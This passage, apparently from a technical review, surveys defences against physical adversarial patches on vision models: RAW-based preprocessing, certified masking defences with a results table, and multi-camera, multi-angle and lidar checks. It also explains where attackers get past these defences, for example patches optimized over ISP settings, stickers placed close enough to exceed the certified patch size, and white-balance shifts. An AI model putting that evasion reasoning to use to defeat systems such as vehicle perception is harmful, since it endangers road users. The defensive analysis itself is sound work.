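An ISP can also remove detail that an attack needs, and *All You Need is RAW* uses this as a defence for image files. One network converts the picture into an estimate of the raw sensor data, which has one colour value at each point instead of three. If the number of pixels stays the same, this discards two thirds of the values. A learned ISP then estimates the missing values from their neighbours. Any part of a perturbation in the discarded values is lost. Neither network needs adversarial images for training. The defence works in front of any classifier but requires running two more networks on each picture.

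A printed pattern that still fools the model has already survived a similar loss in a real sensor and ISP before it reaches this filter, so the filter should usually remove less of it than of a digital perturbation. The filter protects even less against Wei and colleagues' patch, because the attacker has already prepared it for the most harmful ISP settings. In their photographs, a separate tool that finds and removes patches didn't lower the attack's success rate at all, although it had helped a little on digital images.

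They didn't test the patch against the learned ISP from *All You Need is RAW*, and processing outside the range they simulated could still disrupt it. The faint perturbations that failed when Phan and colleagues changed the ISP had not been optimized over a range of simulated processing.

### Certified defences against patches

Certified defences come with a proof that no patch up to a given size can change the model's answer, whatever the patch shows and wherever it is, so the guarantee doesn't depend on which features the patch uses. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) describes PatchCleanser, the best-known example, which covers parts of the image with blank masks placed so that at least one completely covers any such patch.

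PatchCleanser first classifies the image under each mask separately. If all the answers match, it returns that answer. Otherwise, it takes each mask that produced a minority answer and adds every possible second mask. If a minority answer stays the same under every second mask, PatchCleanser returns it.

Suppose a classifier recognizes a clean picture of a swan under every pair of masks, and an attacker adds a patch to make it answer "teapot". Once a mask covers the patch, the picture is identical to a masked clean picture, so the classifier still answers "swan" under any second mask. If the first mask misses the patch, the classifier can't answer "teapot" under every second mask, because one of them will cover the patch and change the answer to "swan". The proof requires only that the patch be small enough for one mask to cover and that the classifier recognize the clean picture with two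 masks on it.

*PatchCURE* (2023) describes a three-way trade-off between certified robustness, ordinary accuracy and computation. The table shows results on ImageNet for a square patch covering 2% of the image, or about 32 by 32 pixels in a 224 by 224 image. Certified accuracy is the share of clean test images that the defence labels correctly and certifies against every such patch. The first two rows come from *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) and the other three from *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which used a different base model.

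| Defence | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PatchCleanser | 83.9% | 62.1% |
| CertMask | 84.5% | 75.5% |
| PatchCURE | 81.4% | 53.4% |
| VOT | 71.4% | 41.2% |
| MRCert | 81.3% | 39.5% |

An undefended model of the type in the first two rows reaches 84.8%, so masking lowers ordinary accuracy very little. VOT uses smoothing, which combines predictions from small parts of the image, and scores about ten points lower than the masking methods tested beside it.

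CertMask has the highest certified accuracy, but its guarantee looks weaker than PatchCleanser's. It uses a single round of masks, and exactly $k$ of them hide any given patch. When the masked predictions differ, it returns a class that appears exactly $k$ times. Suppose $k$ is 6 and the correct class is "swan". A patch could leave the prediction as "swan" under seven masks, change it to "teapot" under six, and scatter the rest among other classes. CertMask would then return "teapot". Such a patch may be hard to make, but a certificate is supposed to hold for every patch. The paper's theorems establish that the masks cover the patch, but that doesn't rule out this case.

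The claimed reduction in computation also depends on the number of masks. Lyu and colleagues emphasize that their method's computation grows in proportion to that number, while PatchCleanser's grows with its square. But by their formula, the setting in the table needs 42 × 28 = 1,176 masked images, while a two-round method with 36 masks would have only 630 different pairs to check.

PatchCleanser and PatchCURE can certify a clean picture in advance, but a system in use may receive an input that already contains a patch. Zhou and colleagues prove that this family of defences can never certify an input whose patch has already changed the undefended model's answer, even when the defence recovers the correct label. MRCert can certify both clean and patched images by checking combinations of up to four masks. When a 16-pixel patch had made the undefended model misclassify an image, MRCert returned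 a correct, certified label 35.1% of the time, compared with 0% for PatchCURE. With a 32-pixel patch, MRCert's rate was 24.8%. Certifying the ImageNet validation set took 34 hours on one graphics card, or about 2.4 seconds per image, which is too slow for a moving vehicle.

The size limit applies to the patch as it appears in the captured image, so whether a sticker is within the limit depends on its distance from the camera. With a focal length of 250 pixels, a sticker 20 centimetres wide spans 25 pixels at 2 metres and 50 at 1 metre, so a guarantee for patches up to 32 pixels wide holds at the first distance but not the second. The proofs also assume that everything outside the patch stays the same, but a large coloured patch can shift the camera's white balance and alter the whole picture. The guarantees do not apply to full-body clothing or the coverage attack, which can change any part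 of the image.

### Comparing cameras, viewpoints and sensors

A system can also compare a detector's confidence on images from two cameras. Ordinary patches made this confidence vary from camera to camera, so a large difference could serve as a warning. Wei and colleagues didn't build such a defence, but their success rates can be used to estimate roughly how effective it could be.

If a system reported a person whenever any of the six cameras used by Wei and colleagues detected one, and the cameras failed independently, AdvPatch would never hide anybody, because it never worked on the iPhone. The patch that Wei and colleagues made without an ISP model would succeed about 11% of the time. Their full camera-agnostic patch would still succeed about 77% of the time, and probably more often in practice, since cameras looking at the same scene tend to fail together. Using several cameras works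 best against attackers who haven't prepared for it. It also requires five extra cameras and six times the computation, and a false detection by any camera becomes a false alarm.

A cheaper version would send the raw data from one camera through two image signal processors (ISPs). A second ISP would have exposed nearly all the perturbations that Phan and colleagues designed for a single one, but an attacker who optimized for both would be much harder to catch.

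Comparing views from different angles offers a similar check. A moving camera can do this without extra hardware, but it has to wait for the second view. On unseen models, the coverage attack's success rate fell by almost half between 15 and 45 degrees, so many patterns that worked at one angle would fail at the other. Wang and colleagues don't report how well the models recognized clean prints at 45 degrees, which would determine how often the check raised a false alarm. An attacker could also reduce the gap in success between angles by optimizing the pattern over many viewpoints.

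Sensors that measure something other than colour should be harder to fool with a print. Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, would still register a car-sized object under any camouflage. Lidar would help less with a road sign, because a stop sign with stickers has the same shape as one without them. Infrared cameras don't record printed colours the way ordinary cameras do, but researchers have made adversarial patches for them too.
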